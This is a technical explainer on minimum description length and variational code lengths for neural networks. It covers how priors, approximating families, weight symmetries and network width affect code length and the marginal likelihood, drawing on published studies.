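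If Alice leaves the coin completely uncertain, sending it takes no bits, but she then codes the flips with badly chosen coins. If she pins it down to within 0.01, the flips take almost as few bits as they can, but sending the coin takes 5.64 bits, which is more precision than ten flips can justify. The true posterior gives the shortest total code length. The uniform distribution from 0.6 to 0.9 roughly approximates it, and its total is only 0.38 bits longer.

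The negative of the variational code length is a lower bound on the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. Bayesian statisticians call the marginal likelihood the evidence, so the bound is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Maximising the ELBO minimises the code length, so Voita and Titov note that any variational method can in principle supply a code length. The term KL(q ‖ w) also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the error that networks drawn from q make on new data. Yang and colleagues use bits-back coding to interpret the term there as a message length too.

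A variational bound is more useful for showing that an architecture compresses the labels than for comparing two architectures. If the variational length is shorter than the uniform code, the Bayesian length must be too. But architecture A may have a shorter variational length than architecture B only because q fits the posterior better in A. Honkela and Valpola still see an advantage in the bound, because the exact evidence can favour a model merely for having symmetries that allow many equivalent parameter settings, even though a user ends up with only one of them in practice. The variational length depends on the distribution the user actually learned.

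### Training a distribution over weights

Alice can write down the true posterior for the coin, but for a network she chooses an approximating family, a set of easy-to-handle distributions, and looks for the member that gives the shortest code. Hinton and van Camp used an independent bell curve for each weight, so a network with W weights has 2W numbers to adjust.

The expected log loss is hard to calculate because noise in the weights passes through every layer. Hinton and van Camp could calculate the expected squared error only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs, and even then they needed large lookup tables. They tested the method by using 128 measurements of a peptide molecule to predict how effective it is. They trained a network with 521 weights on 105 molecules and tested it on 420.

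When they applied the full cost of the weights from the start, training soon made all the weights equal and nearly free of information, and the network predicted the average outcome for every molecule. To avoid this, they multiplied the cost by 0.05 at first and raised the factor to 1 in stages. They ran the training five times and kept the network with the shortest code. Its squared error on the test molecules was 0.286 times the error from always guessing the mean. The same network had a relative error of 0.967 with no penalty on its weights and 0.317 with weight decay. Penalised linear regression reached 0.291, though with a penalty chosen on the test data. The method clearly prevented overfitting, but its advantage over simpler penalties was small and was measured on only one data set.

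The useless network that always predicted the average had the shortest code. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" but did not determine whether the problem was the MDL principle or their way of describing the weights.

Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, made the method usable for almost any network by replacing the exact calculation with sampling. For each training example, the computer draws a set of weights from q and calculates the log loss and its gradient, the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The optimiser uses the average of these gradients to update the means. Updating the variances requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so Graves used the squares of the gradients instead. This substitution is exact only if the network's probabilities match the data.

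The KL term needs no sampling, because there is a formula for bell curves. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and weight i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, then

KL(q ‖ w) = Σᵢ [ln(s/σᵢ) + (σᵢ² + (μᵢ − m)² − s²) / 2s²] nats.

Suppose the prior has mean m = 0 and standard deviation s = 1, and a weight has mean 0.5. Its code length is 2.79 bits if its standard deviation is 0.1, and 0.64 bits if its standard deviation is 0.5. A weight whose distribution is identical to the prior takes 0 bits. If m is 0 and the standard deviations are all fixed, training can change only the squared means in the sum, which is weight decay again.

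The formula also shows how precise each weight should be. Write gᵢ for the gradient of one example's log loss, in nats, with respect to weight i. With Graves's approximation, the code is shortest when

1/σᵢ² = 1/s² + Σ E_q[gᵢ²],

where the sum runs over the training examples. If a weight has no effect on the loss, its gradients are zero, so its standard deviation stays at s and its mean drifts to m. Alice then sends it for free. If each example adds a similar amount to the sum, σᵢ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the cost of the weight grows by about ½ log₂ n bits. That is the same rate per parameter as in the classical formula for stochastic complexity, but here only the weights that affect the predictions incur it.

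Networks usually train on small batches of examples. Alice sends the weights only once for the whole data set, so Graves divides the KL term by the number of batches. With 50,000 examples in batches of 100, the loss for each batch includes 1/500 of the KL term.

Graves tested the method on TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences, by training a network with 139,536 weights to identify phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. With a learned mean and variance for every weight, the network's error rate was 23.8%, compared with 27.1% for ordinary training and 25.4% for training with fixed-size noise added to the weights. Encoding the weights and training labels together took 0.286 times as many bits as encoding the labels with a uniform code over the 39 phonemes. The weights took 0.53 bits each on average, or about 74 kbits in total, compared with nearly 4.5 Mbits at 32 bits per weight.

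Part of the improvement in error may come from training on more data. The ordinary network had to stop training early to avoid overfitting, and Graves held out 184 of the 3,696 training utterances to decide when. The variational network did not overfit and trained on all of them. Graves also used the variances to find dispensable weights. He removed the 78% of weights whose means were less than half a standard deviation from zero, retrained the network, and got an error rate of 23.3%.

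Both studies left some bits out of the code length. Hinton and van Camp fitted the prior to the weights during training and did not count the bits needed to describe it. Graves did the same with a simpler prior. Bob also needs the software that defines the network and its training. Graves warned that if the prior or the software contains much information about the labels, a short code is no longer a reason to expect good predictions. A prior of two numbers shared by 139,536 weights can hold little such information.

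For years the method did not scale to large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, explain that it doubles the number of quantities to learn and adds sampling noise to every step. Their optimiser, IVON, estimates how sharply the loss curves around each mean from the sampled gradient, and uses this to set both the step size and the variance. It takes about as much computation as Adam, the most common optimiser. With IVON, they trained a 773-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2 from scratch and reached a perplexity of 12.6 on held-out text, against 13.0 for a standard variant of Adam. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss in nats, so lower is better. These results show that training a variance for every weight need not harm a large network's predictions, but not that its code is short, since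 a network can predict well on average and still have a large KL term.

### Three reasons for a long code

Suppose Alice trains a network this way and gets a disappointingly large number. Let q* be the member of the approximating family with the shortest code, and q the one she found. Then

L(q) = L(Bayes) + KL(q* ‖ p(θ|D)) + [L(q) − L(q*)].

The bracket is the number of extra bits due to imperfect optimisation. It can be enormous, as Shaw and colleagues found with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The task was to say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A uniform code would need 100,000 bits for the labels of the 100,000 training examples. Training from random weights produced a network that got every training label right but had a KL term of 2.8 million bits. When Shaw and colleagues instead set the weights by hand to carry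 out a simple counting procedure, using the same kinds of prior and approximate posterior, the KL term was about 870 bits. On test strings longer than any in training, the hand-set network was right every time, while the trained one was right 60.4% of the time.

The optimiser's code was more than 3,000 times as long as the short code. Nobody knows how to set weights by hand for photographs, so this comparison is impossible for them, and the size of the bracket remains unknown.

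KL(q* ‖ p(θ|D)) is the extra code length due to a poor approximating family. Even perfect training cannot remove it if no member of the family matches the true posterior. Independent Gaussians, for example, cannot represent the correlation between two weights that must change together to keep the predictions the same. Enlarging the family can shorten the best code and never lengthens it, but it makes optimisation harder.

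Finally, the variational code may be long because the Bayesian code it approximates is itself long. If Alice's ten flips had come out as five heads and five tails, the exact Bayesian code with a uniform prior would take 11.44 bits, more than the ten bits needed to send the flips directly. To shorten it, Alice would have to change the prior or the model class, since the choice of q has no effect on the exact code. For a network, the Bayesian code averages over every weight setting the prior allows, including vast numbers that predict badly, and it can be long if good settings have little prior probability.

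Blier and Ollivier named these three candidates after finding that their variational codes for image labels were much longer than their prequential ones. They tried several Gaussian priors with similar results, so they did not expect the prior to be the main cause, but they left the question open. The causes are hard to separate because training reveals only the total code length. If a new optimiser finds a shorter code in the same family, the old optimiser caused some of the extra length. If a richer family gives a shorter code than any known member of the old family, the old family may have caused some of it. If neither change helps, Alice still can't tell whether she has reached the Bayesian length, because an untried approximation might give a shorter code.

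The peptide result fits this pattern. Hinton and van Camp had already found that the useless network had a shorter code than their best one. Better optimisation could have helped only by finding a network that predicted well and had an even shorter code. If no such network existed, the problem was either the independent bell curves or the Bayesian code they were approximating.

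## How the prior changes the variational code length

Alice and Bob choose the prior over the weights before Alice sees the labels, and it determines how many bits she needs to send a given weight. People often use a bell curve centred on zero, so they only have to choose its standard deviation. For a large network, that choice can change the code length by more bits than the uniform code uses for all the labels.

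### One weight under six priors

Take a weight whose approximate posterior has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Under a prior of width s, the KL term for this weight is

ln(s/0.1) + (0.01 + 1 − s²)/2s² nats.

| Width of the prior | Bits for the weight |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7,282 |
| 0.05 | 290 |
| 0.1 | 72 |
| 1 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 |

When the prior is too wide, the code length grows only with the logarithm of its width. If Alice makes a wide prior ten times wider, it puts about a tenth as much probability near 1, so she needs log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 more bits. A prior that is too narrow can add many more bits, because the negative logarithm of a bell curve grows with the square of the distance from its centre. Under the prior of width 0.05, the weight lies 20 standard deviations from the centre, which adds 20²/2 = 200 nats, or 289 bits, nearly all of the code length.

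Suppose the log loss is a parabola in this weight, curved so that a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 are Alice's best choice under the prior of width 1. If she retrains with width 0.05, the mean drops to 0.2, because leaving the weight at 1 would take 290 bits. The weight then takes 12 bits, but the labels take about 46 bits more than before. If she retrains with width 10, the mean moves only to 1.01 and the standard deviation stays at 0.1, so the predictions barely change, but the code is 2.6 bits longer. A test set would therefore reveal the damage a narrow prior does to the predictions, but not the bits a wide prior adds to the code.

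In a network with 62,000 weights like this one, increasing the prior's width from 1 to 10 adds 161 kbits to the code length, which is almost the length of the uniform code for the CIFAR-10 labels. With a million such weights, it adds 2.6 Mbits. Weights that don't affect the predictions add nothing, because Alice still needs no bits to send them.

The width of the prior can change which architecture people choose when they compare code lengths. Suppose architecture A has 5,000 weights of this kind and needs 80 kbits for the labels, while B has 15,000 and needs 40 kbits. Under the prior of width 1, A takes 96.6 kbits in total and B takes 89.9, so Alice should choose B. Under width 10, A takes 109.6 and B takes 128.9, so she should choose A, even though neither network's predictions have changed noticeably.

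With a quadratic loss and a Gaussian prior, the true posterior is also Gaussian, so the variational and Bayesian code lengths are equal. The exact marginal likelihood is therefore equally sensitive to the prior, and a better approximation to the posterior would not reduce this sensitivity.

### Marginal likelihood and generalisation

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data are under the prior, while most users choosing a network want to know how well it will predict new data after training. These can differ because the log marginal likelihood is a sum of the log probabilities of each data item given the items before it. The first few predictions are based on almost no data, yet they count as much as the last few.

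Lotfi and colleagues' simplest example estimates the mean of a normal distribution with known variance 1. Once the prior variance on the mean exceeds about 10, widening it further has almost no effect on the predictions, but the marginal likelihood keeps falling. A model with a narrow prior in the wrong place can then have a higher marginal likelihood than one with a vague prior, and they construct a case where this happens even though the narrow model fits the data poorly.

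A second experiment compared two models on 100 noisy points drawn from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies. One model had all nine frequencies and the other had only the first three, and every coefficient had a prior of width 1. The nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model. The larger model predicted better once it had seen about 50 points, but its early predictions were so poor that its log marginal likelihood stayed lower until there were 297. Between about 50 and 297 points, the marginal likelihood therefore selects the model that predicts worse.

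Lotfi and colleagues then gave the nine-frequency model the prior that had generated the coefficients, with width 1/d² for frequency d. Its final fit barely changed, but its marginal likelihood rose to about that of the smaller model. Most of the earlier penalty therefore came from a prior that gave high and low frequencies the same width, rather than from the extra frequencies themselves.

They also ranked 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar image collection with 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, with a prior of width 0.1, networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. The correlation was negative at a width of about 3 and more negative at about 32, although the width had little effect on the accuracies. The estimates used the Laplace approximation rather than a variational one. It fits one bell curve around the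 trained weights, based on how sharply the loss curves there, and penalises large networks heavily. This approximation may explain some of the reversal, but not all of it, because the smaller experiments showed the same kind of failure with exact marginal likelihoods.

### Leaving out the early predictions

The remedy that Lotfi and colleagues propose is to drop the early terms. Their conditional marginal likelihood is the probability of the later data given the first m − 1 items:

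log p(D_m, …, D_n | D_1, …, D_{m−1}).

This is the ordinary marginal likelihood of the later items, using the posterior from the earlier ones as the prior. For the wave models, they conditioned on 85 points and averaged over 200 random orderings. They report 28.9 for the model with nine frequencies and 11.45 for the model with three. The first figure is probably an error. It repeats that model's full log marginal likelihood, and 15 points with noise of standard deviation 0.1 can contribute at most about 21 nats. The ranking still agrees with how well the two models predict after 50 points.

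The image classifiers were trained on 80% of the training data, with 5% used to tune the spread of the approximate posterior and the remaining 15% used to compute the score. The score correlated positively with test accuracy at every prior width tested. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were accurate but overconfident. Correcting their confidence improved the correlation.

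This procedure is close to ordinary validation on held-out data. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that the validation loss of predictions averaged over the approximate posterior did about as well. The procedure also doesn't give a code length for the whole data set, because it assumes Bob already has the first 80% of the labels, which Alice would have to send in the MDL setting.

Conditioning does not always choose the better model either. Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, separates two reasons for poor predictions. The prior may conflict with the data, which matters less as data accumulate, or the model class may not contain the truth, which more data does not fix. If the model with the more suitable prior is also further from the truth, it can score better for a long time before the other model scores higher. Dropping some early terms may therefore not be enough,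 and Kirsch gives a binary regression task where the conditional score chooses the worse model for this reason.

### The prior as part of the model

A Bayesian can reply that this sensitivity to the prior is not a defect. On this view, a model consists of an architecture and a prior, and a vague prior makes vague predictions, so the code should be long when a sharper prior would have been right. Lotfi and colleagues agree that the marginal likelihood should be sensitive to the prior. They object only to using it as a proxy for generalisation.

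In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, Fong and Holmes strengthen the reply by proving that the marginal likelihood is a form of cross-validation. This form holds out p items, scores their prediction from the rest, and averages over every choice of items and every p. When p covers the whole data set, the model must predict from the prior alone. With 100 items, half of the values of p leave fewer than 50 for training. That average suits someone who will use the model at all those data sizes, but someone who has 50,000 labels and wants to predict the next one cares only about how well the model predicts at that size.

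The reply is most convincing when the prior expresses real expectations. Few people have expectations about individual weights in a large image classifier, and people use a Gaussian prior because it is convenient. As Lotfi and colleagues point out, people compare models precisely when they don't know which prior is reasonable.

A variational code length depends on both the architecture and the prior. Fortuin (2026), in *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference*, holds that every measure of complexity depends on such choices, so different architectures have no common scale. That is too pessimistic for a particular comparison, because if B has the shorter code at every plausible prior width, the choice of width can't explain its lead. In the example above, the choice of width could explain the lead, so the code lengths couldn't be used to rank the architectures themselves.

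### Learning the width

Rather than guess the width, Alice can fit it to the trained weights and send it to Bob. Setting the derivative of the KL term to zero gives the best common width:

s² = the average of μᵢ² + σᵢ² over the weights.

The squared terms then cancel, and the weights take Σ log₂(s/σᵢ) bits in total. Sending s as a 32-bit number adds almost nothing.

Using a separate width for each layer can save much more. Suppose 5,000 weights in one layer have means of ±1 and standard deviations of 0.1, and 5,000 in another have means of ±0.1 and standard deviations of 0.01. The average is 4.5 bits per weight with one common width and 3.3 bits with a width for each layer, so Alice saves nearly 12 kbits by sending one extra number. Lotfi and colleagues found that learned widths also helped with ranking. When they fitted one width per layer, marginal likelihood and test accuracy correlated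 positively across the 25 networks. When they fitted a single width for the whole network, the correlation was still negative among the convolutional networks.

The method breaks down if Alice can choose a separate prior for each weight. She could centre each prior on the weight's trained value and match its standard deviation to the posterior's. The KL term would then be zero for every weight, even if the network had memorised random labels, because the prior would contain all the information.

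Lotfi and colleagues demonstrate the danger with a Gaussian process, a model that defines a distribution directly over curves. They used a small neural network as the mean of that distribution and trained it to maximise the marginal likelihood of 50 points. The model fitted those points closely but made confident, wrong predictions beyond them.

MDL deals with this by counting the bits for the prior's own parameters, ψ. Shaw and colleagues write the full length as

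L(ψ) + KL(q ‖ w_ψ) + E_q[−log₂ p_θ(D)].

L(ψ), the number of bits needed to encode the prior's parameters, is negligible when those parameters are only a few widths. If they include a mean for every weight, L(ψ) is as large as an ordinary two-part code for the weights, so the total code is no shorter than that one.

### Fitting the prior to some of the labels

Alice can also train the prior on labels that Bob already has. People who prove PAC-Bayes bounds, which use the same KL term to limit error on new data, do this routinely. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* gives the recipe, which is to split the data in two, train the prior on the first part and evaluate the bound on the second. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) states the resulting penalty as

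c = [KL(q ‖ w₁) + ln(2√m/δ)] / m,

where w₁ is the prior trained on the first part, m is the number of examples in the second, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If networks drawn from q make no mistakes on the second part, their error rate on new data is at most 1 − e^(−c).

For a hypothetical network with 50,000 examples and 30,000 weights, each with posterior mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, a fixed prior with standard deviation 1 gives an error bound of 75%. If training on half the examples instead gives each weight a prior with mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.14, the code length per weight falls from 3.3 bits to 0.22. The bound falls to 17%, even though only 25,000 examples remain to evaluate it.

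*On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) shows that a prior fitted to a subset of the data can give a stronger bound than the best prior chosen with full knowledge of the data's distribution but without the sample. The paper reports informative bounds on the error for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

Another approach chooses the prior using the whole sample but limits how much any single example can affect it. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) proves that a looser version of the bound still holds if an algorithm that obeys this limit chooses the prior's mean.

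A code for the whole data set must include the labels in the first part, which a bound can ignore because it concerns only new data. Sending the first 25,000 CIFAR-10 labels with the uniform code takes 83 kbits. For the 30,000 weights above, the better prior saves 93 kbits, so Alice gains only 10 kbits overall. She would do better to code the first part with a model too, and to repeat this with smaller parts, which leads towards the prequential code.

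### Mixture priors and short programs

A Gaussian prior of any width wastes bits on weights that take only a few distinct values. Shaw and colleagues give the example of a weight whose sign carries one random bit. Under a zero-centred Gaussian prior, the posterior has to be far enough from zero that noise rarely flips the sign. If the posterior's mean lies z standard deviations from zero, the shortest code takes ½ log₂(1 + z²) bits, which is 1.7 bits for an error rate of one in a thousand and more for lower error rates. If the prior instead has two narrow peaks, at −1 and +1, Alice needs only one bit to say which peak she means.

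A Gaussian mixture prior combines several bell curves. If training makes the weights cluster at a few values, and the mixture puts a narrow peak on each, the code length per weight approaches the entropy of those values. For a network with 90% of its weights at 0 and 5% each at −1 and +1, this entropy is 0.57 bits per weight. Many weights share the mixture's positions, widths and proportions, so these take few bits to send.

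Shaw and colleagues use such priors to build codes that are asymptotically optimal. Any computer program that predicts the labels gives a two-part code, whose length is the length of the program plus the bits needed to encode the labels under its predictions. A family of transformer codes is asymptotically optimal if, for transformers with limited depth and memory, its shortest code is at most a constant longer than the best two-part code from programs with corresponding limits on time and memory. The constant must not depend on the data or the limits. As the limits grow, the shortest transformer code therefore comes within a constant of what any two-part code can achieve.

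The proof constructs a transformer that acts as an interpreter. Its ordinary weights simulate a simple universal computer, and the program is stored in extra tokens placed before the input, one bit per token. Under a prior with peaks at −1 and +1, a 500-bit program takes 500 bits to send. Unused program tokens keep the prior as their posterior, so they take no bits. All layers share the same weights, so a longer running time doesn't add weights to send, and the interpreter adds only a constant number of bits. The guarantee weakens if the prior doesn't reflect that the program tokens hold discrete values, because each bit of the program may then take more than one bit to send.

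The guarantee applies to the shortest code that exists, which training may not find. In the previous section's experiment on counting ones, the objective strongly favoured the hand-set network, but training from random weights did not find a similar network. Ordinary training, with no penalty on the weights, reached 56.4% accuracy on the longer strings, and minimising the code length from a random start improved on this by only four percentage points.

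To find out why, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network to reproduce its input. The optimiser again ended with a much longer code than a hand-set solution. The components of its mixture prior had merged into a single peak, whereas the hand-set prior had several narrow ones. This could be one cause of the longer code, because peaks save bits only once weights cluster at them, and little pushes the weights to cluster before the peaks exist.

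### What the Gaussian tests cover

Blier and Ollivier remarked that several Gaussian priors gave them similar code lengths, which seems to contradict the one-weight example. The priors had various variances, and one was a conjugate Gaussian, which makes Bayesian updating easy to calculate.

The two findings are compatible. The table above holds the approximate posterior fixed, whereas Blier and Ollivier retrained the network for each prior, so the weights could shrink or spread to suit it. The networks that gave their shortest variational codes were also small. For their main results they used a prior width of 0.05, chosen to make the code short. Under that prior a weight of 1 would take 290 bits, but a network can be trained to use much smaller weights.

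Their remark covers only Gaussian priors. Changing a Gaussian's variance doesn't give it separate peaks, so these tests could not reveal savings from weights that share a few exact values. It is unknown whether a mixture prior would have shortened the codes for image labels. The peaks merged in the experiments by Shaw and colleagues, which suggests that a standard optimiser might not have exploited such a prior.

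Voita and Titov offer some evidence that other priors can do better. They trained small classifiers to identify parts of speech from the internal representations of a language model, using a prior that encourages many weights to be zero and removes whole units from the network. For representations from three different layers, the variational codes took 163, 85 and 103 kbits, each 10 to 12 kbits less than the prequential code for the same labels. Blier and Ollivier had found that the prequential code was shorter on images, but their task and networks differed as well as their prior, so the comparison can't show how much of the reversal the prior caused.

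## How the approximating family changes the variational code length

Even with a good prior, the variational code is longer than the Bayesian code unless Alice's approximating family contains the true posterior. People usually choose a mean-field family that gives each weight an independent Gaussian, which leaves out any correlation between weights.

### Two correlated weights

Suppose the true posterior over two weights is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight and a correlation of r between them. Alice's q has the same means, but its weights are independent and have variances v₁ and v₂. The formula for the KL divergence between two Gaussians gives an excess over the Bayesian code of

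½ [(v₁ + v₂)/(1 − r²) − 2 + ln(1 − r²) − ln(v₁v₂)] nats.

This is smallest when v₁ and v₂ both equal 1 − r², which leaves

−½ log₂(1 − r²) bits.

The excess is 1.2 bits for r = 0.9 and 2.8 bits for r = 0.99. At r = 0.9, Alice's best q gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.44 instead of 1. Under the true posterior, the two weights can vary widely as long as they vary together. Because q treats the weights as independent, it can't represent this, and Alice has to state each weight more precisely than the data require.

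The excess adds up over independent pairs. For a million weights in 500,000 pairs, each with r = 0.9, it would total 599 kbits, 3.6 times the length of the uniform code for the CIFAR-10 labels. Even r = 0.61 would add as many bits as the uniform code uses. A Gaussian family that included every correlation would remove the excess, but it would need about 500 billion correlations for a million weights.

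However, the CIFAR-10 labels are unlikely to produce so many correlated pairs. Alice can always use the prior as q. The weights then take no bits, and if networks drawn from the prior guess roughly uniformly, the labels take about 166 kbits. Her best independent code takes at most that many bits, so it can exceed the Bayesian code by at most about 166 kbits. When a network has far more weights than the labels can determine, Alice's best q therefore moves towards the prior, and her predictions get worse.

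### Many weights doing the work of one

*On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) analyses a model in which this happens and every quantity has a formula. The model predicts a number with the average of K weights. Raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount leaves the average unchanged, so the data determine only the average. The prior on each weight widens as K grows, which keeps the prior variance of the average constant.

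Suppose Alice has 100 observations, and the noise variance equals the prior variance of the average. Under the exact posterior, the variance of the average is about 1% of its prior value, whatever K is. The table compares two independent distributions, one that makes the same predictions as the exact posterior and one that has the shortest code.

| Number of weights | Extra bits, exact predictions | Extra bits, shortest code | Variance of the average under the shortest code, relative to the prior |
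|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 24 | 14 | 9% |
| 100 | 259 | 47 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2,612 | 65 | 91% |

Independent weights can give exactly the right predictions at every K, but doing so adds 2.6 bits for each additional weight. In the shortest code, Alice lets the weights vary almost as freely as they do under the prior, so the excess levels off at about 69 bits. Her average prediction is still correct in this linear model, but she is almost as uncertain as before she saw any data.

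The table also helps explain an apparent contradiction in the literature. Farquhar, Smith and Gal proved in 2020 that networks with at least two hidden layers and independent weights can approximate any posterior over predictions. Kurle and colleagues reply that their proof shows only that a suitable distribution exists, not that training will find it. In the linear model, such a distribution exists for every K, but it never has the shortest code when there is more than one weight.

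Neural networks have the same freedom at any single input, because each unit responds only to a weighted sum of the values it receives, and many changes to its incoming weights leave that sum the same. A change that preserves the sum for one input may alter it for another, so this freedom shrinks as the data become more varied.

### Reordering the units

Another symmetry remains however much data there is. If Alice reorders the hidden units in a layer (those between the network's input and output) and moves their weights with them, the network computes the same function. A layer of d hidden units has d! orderings, so the posterior usually has d! equivalent peaks, and a single bell curve per weight can't fit each peak separately.

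Kurle and colleagues show that if q doesn't cover every ordering of a layer's d units, the code can be up to log₂ d! bits longer. Bits-back coding would return these bits if q covered every ordering. The excess is zero when q equals the prior and largest when the peaks for different orderings are far apart. For 1,000 units, the maximum is 8.5 kbits. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them, so the excess for both layers is at most 17 kbits, or 0.017 bits per weight. Reordering alone therefore can't explain a code that is too long by hundreds of kilobits.

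Symmetry between weight settings can distort training. In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) fitted one Gaussian to a mixture of two, starting it exactly on one of them. When the two were less than about five standard deviations apart, the fitted Gaussian settled midway between them. In a network, the midpoint between two equivalent settings may compute a quite different function. Their smallest example is a network with two weights that outputs max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x). The data come from the function 0.2|x|, so the best settings are (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2). At their midpoint both weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every x.

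They also prove that in wide networks with one hidden layer, the nearest equivalent setting is close relative to the overall size of the weights. This suggests that the problem is worse in wider networks but doesn't prove it, because the effect depends on the distance relative to the width of the peaks.

Their remedy is to average q over all orderings of the d hidden units. This leaves the predictions of a given q unchanged and shortens the code by up to log₂ d! bits. On MNIST, training with the new objective raised test accuracy from 95.43% to 95.55% with 30 hidden units, and by only about 0.03 points with five. The small gain is unsurprising, since averaging saves at most 108 bits with 30 hidden units, while the uniform code for the MNIST labels is 199 kbits.

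*BALI* (Kurle, Klushyn and Herbrich, 2024) avoids the problem by treating each layer as a separate linear regression with its own targets. The posterior over each layer's weights then has a single peak and can include correlations between weights. The method predicted as well as or better than leading Bayesian methods on several benchmarks.

### Switching units off

Weights that stay at the prior take no bits, but they make the network's output noisy. Suppose a hidden unit has 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, all with a prior of standard deviation 1. If using the unit requires each weight to have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the weights take about 336 bits. Alice can instead silence the unit with 6 bits by leaving the incoming weights at the prior and giving the outgoing weight a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The unit is therefore worth using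 only if it shortens the code for the labels by more than about 330 bits.

This helps explain why variational codes favour small networks. Some of this pruning is appropriate under MDL, since a unit that saves few bits isn't worth describing, but Trippe and Turner found that it can go too far. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) report in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that, in Trippe and Turner's results, larger networks lost more units, and simpler models that didn't allow pruning often predicted better.

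Silencing units also becomes less worthwhile as networks get wider. The output of a layer of M units is commonly divided by √M, so the total noise from idle units stays about the same at any width. Halving the variance of that noise takes 0.14 bits per unit, or 139 bits for 1,000 units and 139 kbits for a million. The benefit to the predictions doesn't grow with M, so beyond some width Alice does best to leave the noise in.

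### Why wide networks revert to the prior

Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, study a linear network with one hidden layer, d inputs, M hidden units and a single output. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have the same scale. At the optimum, at most one hidden unit has weights with non-zero means. This alone does not limit the functions the network can represent, because a single hidden unit can compute all of them.

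If M is large enough, however, even that unit is switched off. Suppose Alice wants the average prediction to be a linear function of the inputs with coefficients w. In their set-up, the non-zero means take at least √(dM)·‖w‖ nats, where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w. They shorten the code for the data by at most (n/σ²)·‖R‖·‖w‖ nats, where n is the number of examples, σ² is the noise variance and R holds the least-squares coefficients. Both amounts are proportional to ‖w‖, so no prediction is worth its bits if

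M > n²‖R‖² / (dσ⁴).

With 100 examples, ten inputs, a noise variance of 1 and ‖R‖ = 1, this happens above 1,000 hidden units. Alice's average prediction is then zero for every input. The exact posterior of a very wide network would predict 91% of the least-squares value from the same data, so the independent family causes the failure.

Coker and colleagues prove a similar result for non-linear networks of any depth. They consider the predictive distribution, meaning the distribution of outputs that random weights produce. As the width grows, the predictive distribution of the best mean-field q converges to that of the prior. The theorem requires the following conditions:

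- The data set is fixed, and the noise in the outcomes is Gaussian.
- The weights have independent standard normal priors, and each hidden layer's contribution is divided by √M.
- The activation function, which is the non-linear function each unit applies, has a bounded slope and is odd, so that φ(−t) = −φ(t). The function tanh qualifies, and a more general version of the theorem covers the sigmoid.

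The proof first bounds the KL term of Alice's best q. She could use the prior as q, so this KL term can't exceed what the best q saves on the data compared with the prior, and the bound doesn't depend on M. For an odd activation function, a KL term bounded in this way can change the mean and variance of the output only by an amount that shrinks like 1/√M. So in a very wide network the best q predicts the data hardly better than the prior does, and its KL term, which can't exceed that small saving, must shrink to zero as M grows.

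The activation function has to be odd because otherwise Alice can change the predictions using few nats. For example, the ReLU function, max(0, t), which most image classifiers use, has an average output under the prior that is positive and depends on the input. If Alice shifts the mean of every outgoing weight by 1/√M, these averages add up to a function that doesn't vanish as M grows, and the shifts take only half a nat in total. Coker and colleagues construct data that this function fits well, so the best q doesn't revert to the prior for those data. In their experiments on other data, wide ReLU networks still fitted worse than narrow ones, though they didn't always approach the prior.

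The theorem does not show that networks of ordinary width ignore their data, because Coker and colleagues call their bounds too loose for such widths. In the linear example above, with 50,000 examples and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the threshold would be about 814,000 hidden units. With very little data, the effect appears at much smaller widths. When Coker and colleagues trained networks on two points with targets of −1 and +1, the average prediction was within about 0.01 of zero at widths above 1,000.

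*Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (Huix, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to ReLU and to cross-entropy loss for networks with one hidden layer, but it divides the output by M instead of √M. Zhang and Randrianarisoa point out that the prior over functions then concentrates on a single function as M grows. With a fixed data set, the exact posterior would concentrate on that function too. A long code in this setting is therefore due to a poor prior, and a better approximating family would not shorten it.

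### Down-weighting the KL term

Many people who train Bayesian networks multiply the KL term by a factor T below one, which often improves the predictions. This is the same as raising the likelihood to the power 1/T and is called likelihood tempering. Huix and colleagues argue that wide networks need tempering, with a factor that depends on the numbers of units and examples, because otherwise either the KL term or the fit to the data dominates.

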